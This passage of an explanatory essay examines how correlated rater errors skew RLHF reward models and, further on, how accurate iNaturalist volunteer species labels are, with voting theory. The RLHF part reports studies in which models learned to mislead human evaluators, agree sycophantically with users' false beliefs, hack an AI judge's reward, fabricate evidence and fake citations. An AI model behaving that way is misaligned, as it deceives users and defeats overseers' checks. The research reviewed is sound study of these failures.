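or 44% of comparisons. The fitted gap is ln(0.44 / 0.56), about −0.24, so the reward model scores the dangerous answer higher.

More data makes this worse, because it gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong value. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.64 to 0.15, and the correct answer has roughly a one-in-ten chance of winning a majority by luck. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval runs from about −0.28 to −0.20, and that chance is close to zero.

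The correction for random errors doesn't help either. A developer who assumed that raters erred at random 20% of the time would adjust 44% to (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 40%, which is further from the truth.

How many knowledgeable raters would be enough? If a share k of raters know the answer and the rest choose the wrong one with probability w, the correct answer wins k + (1 − k)(1 − w) of comparisons. Setting this to one half gives

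k = 1 − 1/(2w)

| How often the other raters choose the wrong answer (w) | Share of knowledgeable raters needed to break even (k) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |

If raters who don't know the answer choose the wrong one 70% of the time (w = 70%), the break-even share of raters who know it is about 29%. If they guess at random between two answers, the right answer will get most of the labels even when only one rater in a hundred knows it, given enough labels. By the rough calculation from GPQA, outsiders knew 12% of the answers, which would be enough only if they chose the wrong answer less than about 57% of the time when they didn't know.

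This can happen even when the raters don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If working conditions push raters' preferences in one direction, the shift can remain after aggregation. Their paper proposes this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but doesn't show that stress has this effect. Specialists' differences can also have a direction, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found with three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*.

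In the simvastatin example, the error rate for the pair is 56%. The average for a whole dataset can be much lower and hide pairs with error rates above one half. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in the HH-RLHF preference data at 39%, and notes that noise depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content of the two answers.

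Researchers often test whether a training method can cope with bad labels by swapping the winner and loser in a fixed share of pairs, picked at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol. A method can pass this test and still fail when raters all trust the same confident wrong answer.

### What the reward model learns about other questions

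A reward model learns features that predict which answers raters prefer, rather than storing a separate score for every pair. It then applies those features to questions that no rater has seen.

Suppose the correct answer is the more confident one in half of the pairs that the same raters compare. It wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of comparisons in those pairs, a gap of 1.15, and 44% in the other half, a gap of −0.24. If the reward model gives an answer a points for being correct and b points for being confident, then a + b = 1.15 and a − b = −0.24, so a is about 0.46 and b is about 0.70.

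The reward model has learned to reward correctness, but it rewards confidence one and a half times as much. This would be easy to miss because the raters chose the correct answer in 60% of comparisons. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that the reward model can recognise a correct answer. If it can't, it can still learn to reward confidence.

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, which makes it possible to see how training changes those reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that before training, such models mostly pointed to concrete evidence, such as the exact location of an error. After training only on which answer had won, their verdicts still looked fine, but they more often made generic claims that one answer was more correct, or praised one answer without comparing it with the other.

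### Why training makes a fixed flaw worse

When raters grade a fixed set of answers, their mistakes affect only those answers, but RLHF trains the model to produce answers that score well, including those that raters overrate.

The simplest form of this search is best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model gives the confident wrong answer about simvastatin one time in five, and the reward model scores that answer highest, even if only by a tiny margin. Users then see the wrong answer whenever at least one draw produces it. The chance of that is 20% with one draw, 59% with four (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% with sixteen, although the reward model is the same in each case.

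RLHF is gentler, because it usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Here is what happens to a model that starts with the correct answer 80% of the time, using the gap of −0.24:

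| Strength of training (β) | How often the model gives the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 26% |

If the gap were +1.05, as it was with random errors in the earlier example, β = 1 would instead raise the share of correct answers to 92%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers. They apply this to sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the reward gap that leads to sycophancy, so labels on other pairs won't fix it.

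When training changes the model only slightly and raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, whether the model learns to agree or to correct depends on the average gap in score between the two answers, not on how many pairs each side wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair, where it is obviously wrong. The average gap then slightly favours correction. A few comparisons that nearly everyone gets right can therefore outweigh many in which a small majority chooses wrongly.

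Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, made agreement more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest. So optimisation helps where the reward favours the truth, and isn't harmful in itself.

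Under this rule, training can only shift probability between answers that the original model sometimes gives, which limits the damage. If the original model almost never endorses the drug combination, training has little to amplify. However, the rule assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and real training may behave differently.

When raters label answers as correct or incorrect, a rater who lets bad answers through is usually worse for training than one who is too strict. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that approving a failed attempt rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas rejecting a successful one mainly slows learning.

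### Testing trained models on people

If a model exploited only quirks of the reward model, such as scoring very long answers too highly, a developer who read a few outputs would soon notice. Exploiting people's weaknesses is more serious, because the developer may share them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether models do this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

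The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired online, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a programming test, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

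Wen and colleagues trained the reading model, based on Llama-2-7B, with RLHF twice, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded the programming model, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

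Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but people approved more of the answers:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in approval, in percentage points** | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| **Evaluators' error rate, before and after** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

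Wen and colleagues call the last row the false positive rate because they count an approval as a positive. It is the share of errors that evaluators failed to catch on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). But the outputs had changed. The reading model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsense, and afterwards it was more convincing. After RLHF, the programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

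Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF itself, caused most of the problem.

The experiment is a less direct test of ignorance, because its evaluators could read the passages and knew Python but were short of time. Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. The models were also small, even for 2024, and the reward for code was simulated. It copied the evaluators' habit of writing a few easy tests, so it is not very surprising that the trained model's programs got past easy tests.

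### Was it a fair test?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) review the original study's code and rerun part of its reading experiment. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that major bugs made this far more likely in the original study than in ordinary RLHF.

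The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code cut the passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to under 500, so the model in training received only the start. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to settle the question, it answered no in 86–88% of cases. They also reran the original code, and the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

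They then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. In this version, the model earned its reward by getting more questions right. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%.

Another run used the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the run did not show reward hacking as Chandna and colleagues define it. This weakens their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result, because the shortened passages did not reproduce that result with a different model and prompts. Their definition is also too narrow to cover what Wen and colleagues found in people, whose approval rose while correctness stayed flat. Chandna and colleagues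 did not repeat the human evaluations, the run with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment. They found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The original researchers replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training tools often shorten text, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long reference for every answer. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

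The critique is right that the paper did not describe these choices, and that readers shouldn't take its percentages as typical of RLHF. But a reward model that scores the argument without the passage is in much the same position as an untrained rater reading about simvastatin, so the experiment is still relevant to raters who cannot check. The shortened text given to the model in training is harder to defend. That model usually had no way to find the right answer, so it could improve its score almost only by becoming more persuasive. A current chatbot has often learned the pharmacology and could give a truthful answer.

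### Stronger models and newer tests

A Google DeepMind experiment avoids this problem because its model could learn to solve the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge whether its answers were right. They had the true answers but did not use them in this training.

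At first the training worked. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, although the judge could solve only about 67% of them itself. A judge can evidently teach a model to do better than the judge. But as training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An even weaker judge failed sooner. The reward was the average of eight separate verdicts from the judge on each answer, so repeating the judgement did not prevent this. (Adding an opponent who criticised each answer helped a good deal.)

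The best time to stop would have been at the peak, but only someone with the true answers could locate it. A developer watching the reward would have thought the model was still improving.

Stronger optimisation can also lead models to invent facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. The models were supposed to use only the evidence in the record, but their reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, 100 training steps raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six.

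During the same training, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked about them directly. Some of the false claims may therefore be errors that training rewarded, without any plan to deceive. Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion itself, which is cruder than asking raters for the better answer. They also used the same AI model as the juror and as the auditor that counted the fabrications.

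In both of these experiments, an AI took the place of the human rater, but there is separate evidence that capable models can lead people to wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade, and quiz scores fell when it argued for wrong answers. The researchers suggest Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that changes which made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive prompt in that study, which emphasised information, substantially reduced accuracy. In the quiz, though, the researchers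 assigned Claude its answers, so the result shows how a model can affect people's judgement but not what preference labels teach it to do.

Fake references may be an example in models that people already use. Real and fake references look equally good to a rater who doesn't look them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models, some fresh from their initial training on text (base models) and others at later stages, such as preference training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before the later stages and 56.7% after them. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in the three base models. A simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations chose the later versions' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

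Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Fabrication did not rise most where he had predicted it would be most tempting, and models that have learned to follow instructions may supply citations just because someone asked for them. Separating these explanations would require training the same model twice, once with raters who look up every reference and once with raters who don't.

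## How accurate are species identifications by volunteers?

iNaturalist is a website and app where people upload photographs or sound recordings of wild plants, animals and fungi, and other users try to name the species. Most of the people who identify other users' finds are experienced, according to Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, but nobody has to pass a test first.

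### How a record becomes Research Grade

iNaturalist calls each upload an observation and gives it one of three grades. An observation with no date or place is Casual, and so is a zoo animal or a garden plant. One that has the basic details starts as Needs ID. It becomes Research Grade once at least two people have identified it and more than two thirds of them agree on the species. Two out of two is enough, and so is three out of four, but two out of three falls just short. Each week iNaturalist sends Research Grade observations with open licences to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that many researchers use.

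On iNaturalist, everyone's vote counts equally, whereas the similar platforms iSpot and Pl@ntNet give more influence to users with a good record. The photographer also has a vote. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a beetle and labels it "ladybird". Another user says it is a seven-spotted ladybird, and the photographer, who doesn't know the species, clicks to agree. The observation is now Research Grade, although only one person had an opinion about the species. An identifier who commented on iNaturalist's *Experiments to estimate the accuracy of iNaturalist observations* (2024) guessed that 80–90% of wrong Research Grade labels arise this way. Another user replied that a suggested name often helps observers recognise the species for themselves.

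Identifiers don't have to name a species. If the photograph is blurry, they can stop at the genus, or at "insects". Callaghan and colleagues explain that an observation can even become Research Grade at genus level if users decide that nobody could identify it more precisely. On the blog page that opens with Loarie's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), iNaturalist tells new identifiers that it is always fine to skip an observation, whereas Google's contractors had instructions not to skip tasks. Volunteers who know only butterflies can spend all their time on butterflies, so the accuracy of iNaturalist's labels partly reflects that volunteers mostly choose what to identify.

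### The accuracy experiments

Since January 2024, iNaturalist has run a series of experiments to find out how many of its labels are right. Each one has four steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of observations.
2. For each observation, they look for about five validators. These are users who have made at least three "improving" identifications of the taxon on its label, a taxon being any named group such as a species, genus or family. An identification is improving if the user was the first to suggest that taxon and other users later agreed.
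3. The validators identify the observation as exactly as they can.
4. Staff compare the validators' answers with the existing label and score it as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

If an observation is labelled as a seven-spotted ladybird, for example, staff score the label as correct when the validators name the same species. They score it as incorrect when the validators name a different species or say that the photograph shows some kind of ladybird but doesn't support an exact name. They score it as uncertain when the validators say only that it is a ladybird and they don't know which, when validators contradict each other, or when nobody qualified replies.

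iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* describes a first round of checks in which staff sampled 1,000 observations and contacted 1,232 potential validators, 887 of whom took part. The average observation had four validators. Of the 534 Research Grade labels in the sample, 95% were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. Eight of the 13 incorrect labels named the wrong organism, three were more specific than the photograph could support, and two were on observations that combined photographs of different organisms.

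A correct label can still be nearly useless, such as "animal" for a beetle, so iNaturalist also calculates precision, which is 1 divided by the number of species in the labeled taxon. A species name scores 100%, and a genus with four species scores 25%. Research Grade labels averaged 99% precision. When staff added the Needs ID observations, average precision fell to 75% and the share of correct labels fell to 90%.

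In later rounds, staff matched validators to places as well as taxa and drew larger samples:

| Round | Observations sampled | Where validators had earned their record | Research Grade labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| **February 2024** | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| **March 2024** | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| **May 2024** | 10,000 | Same country, with rare exceptions | 95% |
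| **December 2025** | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

In the February round, 79% of Needs ID labels were correct, according to iNaturalist's *A second experiment to learn about the accuracy of iNaturalist observations* (2024). Some of the gap between 79% and 97% is probably due to how easy the species are to identify rather than to the voting, because a mallard gets two matching votes much faster than an obscure fly. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports that validators had assessed 22,000 observations by the end of the May round, 12,464 of them Research Grade.

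The fall to 91% in December 2025 overstates the decline in accuracy. Only about 1% of the Research Grade labels (76) were incorrect. The other 8% were uncertain, meaning that no qualified person reviewed the observation in time, and iNaturalist had contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before. Staff write in the results, on the same blog page as Loarie's post, that many of the uncertain labels are almost certainly right.

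This explanation overstates how accurate the uncertain labels are likely to be. Under the scoring rules, a label also counts as uncertain when validators look at the photograph and can't confirm the species. In the first round, only 3 of the 14 uncertain Research Grade labels had not been reviewed. In 7 cases the validators thought the label might be right but couldn't rule out other species, and in 4 they contradicted each other. Labels like these are probably wrong more often than the rest.

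Validators don't all use the uncertain option the same way either. One commented under iNaturalist's first announcement that some people choose it when they are quite sure the label is wrong, because of how the site handles open disagreement. A user in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* (2026) knew of correct labels that were counted as uncertain because validators stopped at the genus when the animal belonged to an unfamiliar subspecies. If we trust the validators, we can safely say only that between 91% and 99% of Research Grade labels in the December round were right.

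### Can we trust the validators?

iNaturalist states openly that it assumes validators don't make mistakes. But it chooses them by their record on iNaturalist, and a user builds that record by suggesting names that other users accept.

Suppose a region has a common beetle and a rare one that looks almost the same, and local users have heard only of the common one. Someone photographs the rare beetle, Anna gives it the common name, and Ben agrees, which gives Anna one improving identification of the common beetle. After two more, she qualifies as a validator for it. When a mislabelled rare beetle turns up in the random sample, Anna confirms the label and the experiment counts it as correct. Anna's and Ben's errors are correlated, like those of the two raters who both believed that clarithromycin was harmless with simvastatin. A user commenting on the 2017 experiment described below similarly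 pointed out that an identification can win support because it is the only well-known name for something people often misidentify.

This is more likely because staff look for validators with a record of identifying the taxon on the label, which may be the wrong taxon. A validator from the March 2024 round, commenting on iNaturalist's *A larger experiment to learn about the accuracy of iNaturalist observations* (2024), pointed out that people who name a species too confidently could be the only ones eligible to check that name.

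Three successes is also a low bar, and iNaturalist doesn't weigh failures against them. Scott Loarie of iNaturalist conceded under the first set of results that someone could label 1,000 unknown insects as honey bees, get three right by luck, and qualify. Yet failures help predict accuracy. In 2017, iNaturalist had modelled the accuracy of about 3,000 observations from their identifiers' past records. The model estimated a 99% chance of a correct label when the identifiers had 200 successes between them and no failures, but 62% when they had ten of each.

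### Validators could see the existing label

Loarie also confirmed that validators could see all the earlier identifications. They could see each other's answers too. He argued that this didn't matter, because the purpose was to test the labels rather than the validators. His argument holds only if validators never accept a label they couldn't have reached themselves.

iNaturalist added that validators' mistakes could just as well make the labels look worse as better. A visible label gives a reason to expect them to look better, since a validator who is unsure and clicks to agree will turn some wrong labels into correct ones. If validators let through a share m of the wrong labels and never reject a right one, then

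true error rate = measured error rate / (1 − m)

Validators found 2% of labels incorrect in the first round. The true error rate would be 4% if they missed half the errors and 10% if they missed four in five. The experiments provide no estimate of m, the share of errors that validators miss. Validators contradicted each other on only 1.6% of observations in the first round and 1.2% in the second, but they could read each other's answers, which makes agreement more likely.

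One user defended the open design by pointing out that museum taxonomists also see the names earlier experts attached to a specimen. But a taxonomist with the specimen in hand can check it properly, and the worry here is about people who can't.

There is one blind test to compare with. In the 2017 mailing-list thread *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, Loarie proposed recruiting specialists to name observations without seeing the existing identifications. iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* gives results for the first 1,156 observations. The specialists confirmed or refined 88% of the labels, put 8% in a different group and thought 4% were too exact. After about 3,000 observations, the share of correct labels was 92%. In the first 2024 round, where the existing identifications were visible, the share was 90% for Research Grade and Needs ID labels together.

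Those results are close, which is mildly reassuring. But the 2017 specialists could skip photographs they couldn't identify to species, which probably removed many of the labels most likely to be wrong. Working blind also made some of them less accurate. One reported a much higher error rate than usual because the hidden notes often described a plant's habitat or scent, or indicated which of several plants in the picture was the subject.

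### What outside specialists found

*Quantifying error in occurrence data* (White, Soltis and colleagues, 2023) compared iNaturalist's Research Grade observations with specimens from herbaria (collections of preserved plants), without relying on iNaturalist's own validators. The researchers chose ten plant families from the southeastern United States that ranged from easy to hard to identify in photographs. For each family, they sampled 500 iNaturalist observations and 500 digitised herbarium specimens and checked the images against the standard regional guide, having expected iNaturalist to do worse.

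| | iNaturalist, Research Grade | Herbarium specimens |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 84.3% | 76.3% |
| **Incorrect** | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| **Outdated name** | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| **Impossible to tell from the images** | 13.9% | 14.5% |

Of the labels that the botanists could judge correct or incorrect, 98.4% of iNaturalist's and 95.9% of the herbaria's were correct. A developer who hires specialists to write an answer key should expect a few errors in it too.

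The comparison is somewhat unfair to the herbaria. Research Grade observations are those on which volunteers agreed, whereas the herbarium sample had no such filter. Most specimens had a single image, while many iNaturalist observations had several, and looking at the extra images settled 113 observations that had at first seemed impossible to judge. A botanist in the herbarium could also examine the specimen itself under a microscope. White and colleagues could see the existing name in the file name while they judged each image, so their error rates may be too low for both sources.

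Specialists have also reviewed iNaturalist's plant records from Western Australia, which still has no complete guide to its roughly 11,000 native plant species. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes the results, published in 2025. The number of Research Grade observations rose by 250%. The specialists added more than 5,000 new Research Grade identifications and narrowed more than 2,400 vague labels to species, so much of what the volunteers had left unfinished could be identified from the photographs.

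Termites are harder to identify, and telling their species apart often takes a microscope. For *Evaluating the data quality of iNaturalist termite records* (Hochmair, Scheffrahn and colleagues, 2020), a termite specialist therefore judged 2,201 observations from the Americas only at the level of genus and higher groups. At these levels, Research Grade labels were no more accurate than the rest.

Hochmair and colleagues still thought the lower-grade records good enough to help map where termites live. But a termite's genus was no more likely to be right when two votes matched. The test also provides little evidence about South America, which had only five Research Grade termite observations, compared with 394 in North America. Worldwide, just 13% of termite observations had reached Research Grade, so users had at least not agreed on confident names for most of them.

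Some photographs don't show enough to identify the species, however skilled the viewer. Sedges, which are grass-like plants, account for much of the "impossible to tell" row in the table above. White and colleagues also cite work by McMullin on species that people can normally separate only with a microscope or a chemical test, so an ordinary photograph is usually not enough. A professor can do no better than a volunteer with such a photograph, and both should name only the genus.

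### What an average of 95% hides

iNaturalist attributes its high averages largely to a small number of common, easy species such as mallards and monarch butterflies. In the first sample, the typical label was for a taxon with over 16,000 observations. Its estimates for less familiar groups are lower or very uncertain:

| Research Grade labels | Number checked | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
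|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything, first two rounds** | 1,109 | 96% | 94–97% |
| **All fungi, first two rounds** | 19 | 95% | 74–100% |
| **Common European fungi, third round** | not stated | 81% | 68–91% |
| **Rare North American insects, all five rounds** | 74 | 76% | 64–85% |
| **Rare African insects, first two rounds** | 5 | 60% | 15–95% |

"Rare" here means that a taxon has few observations on iNaturalist, fewer than 1,000 for the African insects and apparently fewer than 100 for the North American ones. The 24% of labels on rare North American insects that were not counted as correct include uncertain ones, so fewer than 24% may be wrong. A sixth round in early 2026 showed a similar pattern. Users discussing its charts in *Accuracy Experiment* noted that accuracy was lowest for taxa with 100 or fewer observations and was also low for fungi.

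Weak results like these hardly affect the average. If 2% of labels belong to rare species, and volunteers get 76% of those and 96% of the others right, overall accuracy is still 95.6%. That average would mislead someone who wants to know about a rare insect. Similarly, raters might be right about 95% of drug questions because most of them are about paracetamol, and still be wrong about simvastatin and clarithromycin.

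Labels for rare species can be unreliable even when people recognise rare and common species equally well. Suppose users photograph the common beetle in the earlier example 10,000 times and the rare one 100 times. This time they know both species and name 99% of each correctly.

| | Labelled common | Labelled rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Really common** | 9,900 | 100 |
| **Really rare** | 1 | 99 |

Overall accuracy is 99%, and nearly every "common" label is right. But 100 of the 199 "rare" labels are wrong, because there are so many common beetles to mistake for rare ones. Something similar may have happened with the lesser white-fronted goose, which is easy to confuse with a more common relative. A contributor to the 2017 mailing-list thread complained that most observations of it were misidentifications, captive birds or repeated photographs.

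Mistakes in the other direction are harder to find. If users gave all 100 rare beetles the common name, the rare beetle would disappear from the records. But about 99% of the "common" labels would still be right, so someone who started from the labels and checked them would see little wrong.

Difficulty also depends on the place. Loarie said he can confidently identify a ghost crab in eastern Australia, where there are two possible species, but not in Southeast Asia, where there are about six. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a user from Tasmania explains that he must seem like an expert in several genera because the island has only a few species of each. People in the state of Victoria know more but have more species to choose between, so they give exact names less often, and a count of successful identifications would favour the Tasmanian.

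Poorly recorded regions may also have only a handful of people who can identify a given group of species. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a user says that people in southern Africa habitually agree with known experts because of their reputation. This does no harm when the expert is right, but ten agreeing votes may reflect only one person's judgement, and readers can't tell this from the vote count.

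A bigger random sample is a slow way to learn about rare species, because most of the extra checks go to common ones such as mallards. iNaturalist concluded after 22,000 observations that it would probably have to sample rare taxa deliberately. One validator had already suggested weighting each observation by 1 divided by the square root of the number of observations in its group. A group with 10,000 observations would then appear ten times as often as a group with 100, instead of a hundred times as often. Staff could still recover the overall average by giving common observations more weight when they calculate it. A developer could sample medical answers in the same way, so that pharmacists spend less time confirming well-known facts about paracetamol.

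## When do more raters make a label better?

iNaturalist can settle a species name with two matching votes, while other projects collect ten or twenty for each photograph and take the most common answer. Extra votes help if raters are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. Otherwise they can make a label worse.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. A question has two possible answers, and one is correct. Every rater has the same probability of being right, and knowing that one rater is right tells us nothing about the others. If that probability is above one half, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right, and a large enough majority is almost certain to be. (The number of raters should be odd, to avoid ties.)

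Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which raters are right. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.32, so the majority does worse than one rater alone.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
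|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 84% | 98% |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% |
| **40%** | 32% | 15% |

In the earlier example of raters who mostly went by confidence, the correct answer about simvastatin won 44% of comparisons. A majority vote of five such raters would be right 39% of the time, and a majority vote of 27 only about a quarter of the time.

### More than two options

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. Raters then only have to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any one of the wrong answers. If they choose the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correct answer wins without a tie 51% of the time with 11 raters, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301.

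Plurality voting therefore works best when mistakes are spread over many wrong answers. If the 60% of votes that are mistaken all went to one lookalike species, the correct answer would usually lose. When raters give a preference between a right and a wrong answer, all mistaken votes go to the same wrong answer.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even secret votes have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. For example, raters who all look at the same blurry photograph may misread it in the same way.

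Let r be the average correlation between two raters' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the raters always make mistakes on the same items. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. With correlated votes, the variance is

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

because each rater shares some variation with each of the n − 1 others. Setting this equal to v/m, the variance for m independent raters, gives the effective number of raters:

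m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 27 raters are worth about 4 independent ones (27/6.2). As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of these raters is worth more than 5 independent ones.

This formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation, r, was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent raters. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two independent raters on similar questions. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth between four and six independent ones. The comparison between humans and models is rough, because the human estimate drew votes from a pool as if the annotators were interchangeable.

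Better raters can have more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI raters choose the better of two responses. Ten votes from small open models, each about 63% accurate, were equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 92% accurate on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. The majority vote of these three was still right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority of the ten.

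The effective number measures how precisely the votes estimate the share of raters who would choose each answer. As that comparison shows, it doesn't measure how often the majority is right. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. They are right 70% of the time overall, and r is about 0.19. If their errors were independent, the majority vote of 27 raters would be right almost 99% of the time. Here it is right 80% of the time, because it gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading one wrong. Adding raters can't raise this figure, because the available evidence would still lead most of them to the wrong answer on the misleading items.

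Correlation can also make a comparison between two AI systems look more certain than it is. If a developer collects ten votes on each of 100 items, the sample size is 100, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of responses and tested whether one side was better. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

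### Snapshot Serengeti

Snapshot Serengeti is a well-documented case in which repeated voting by untrained people works. Researchers placed 225 cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. Heat and motion triggered the cameras, which usually took bursts of three photographs by day. By May 2013 they had produced 1.2 million of these image sets, most of them triggered by heat or moving grass rather than animals. More than 28,000 registered volunteers sorted the sets on a website run by Zooniverse, a citizen-science platform.

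Volunteers needed no training and took no test. They chose from a list of 48 species and groups, which they could narrow down by features such as the shape of the horns or the pattern of the coat. They could also click "nothing here", but there was no "I don't know" button, because people had overused one in a trial. The site stopped showing an image set once it had:

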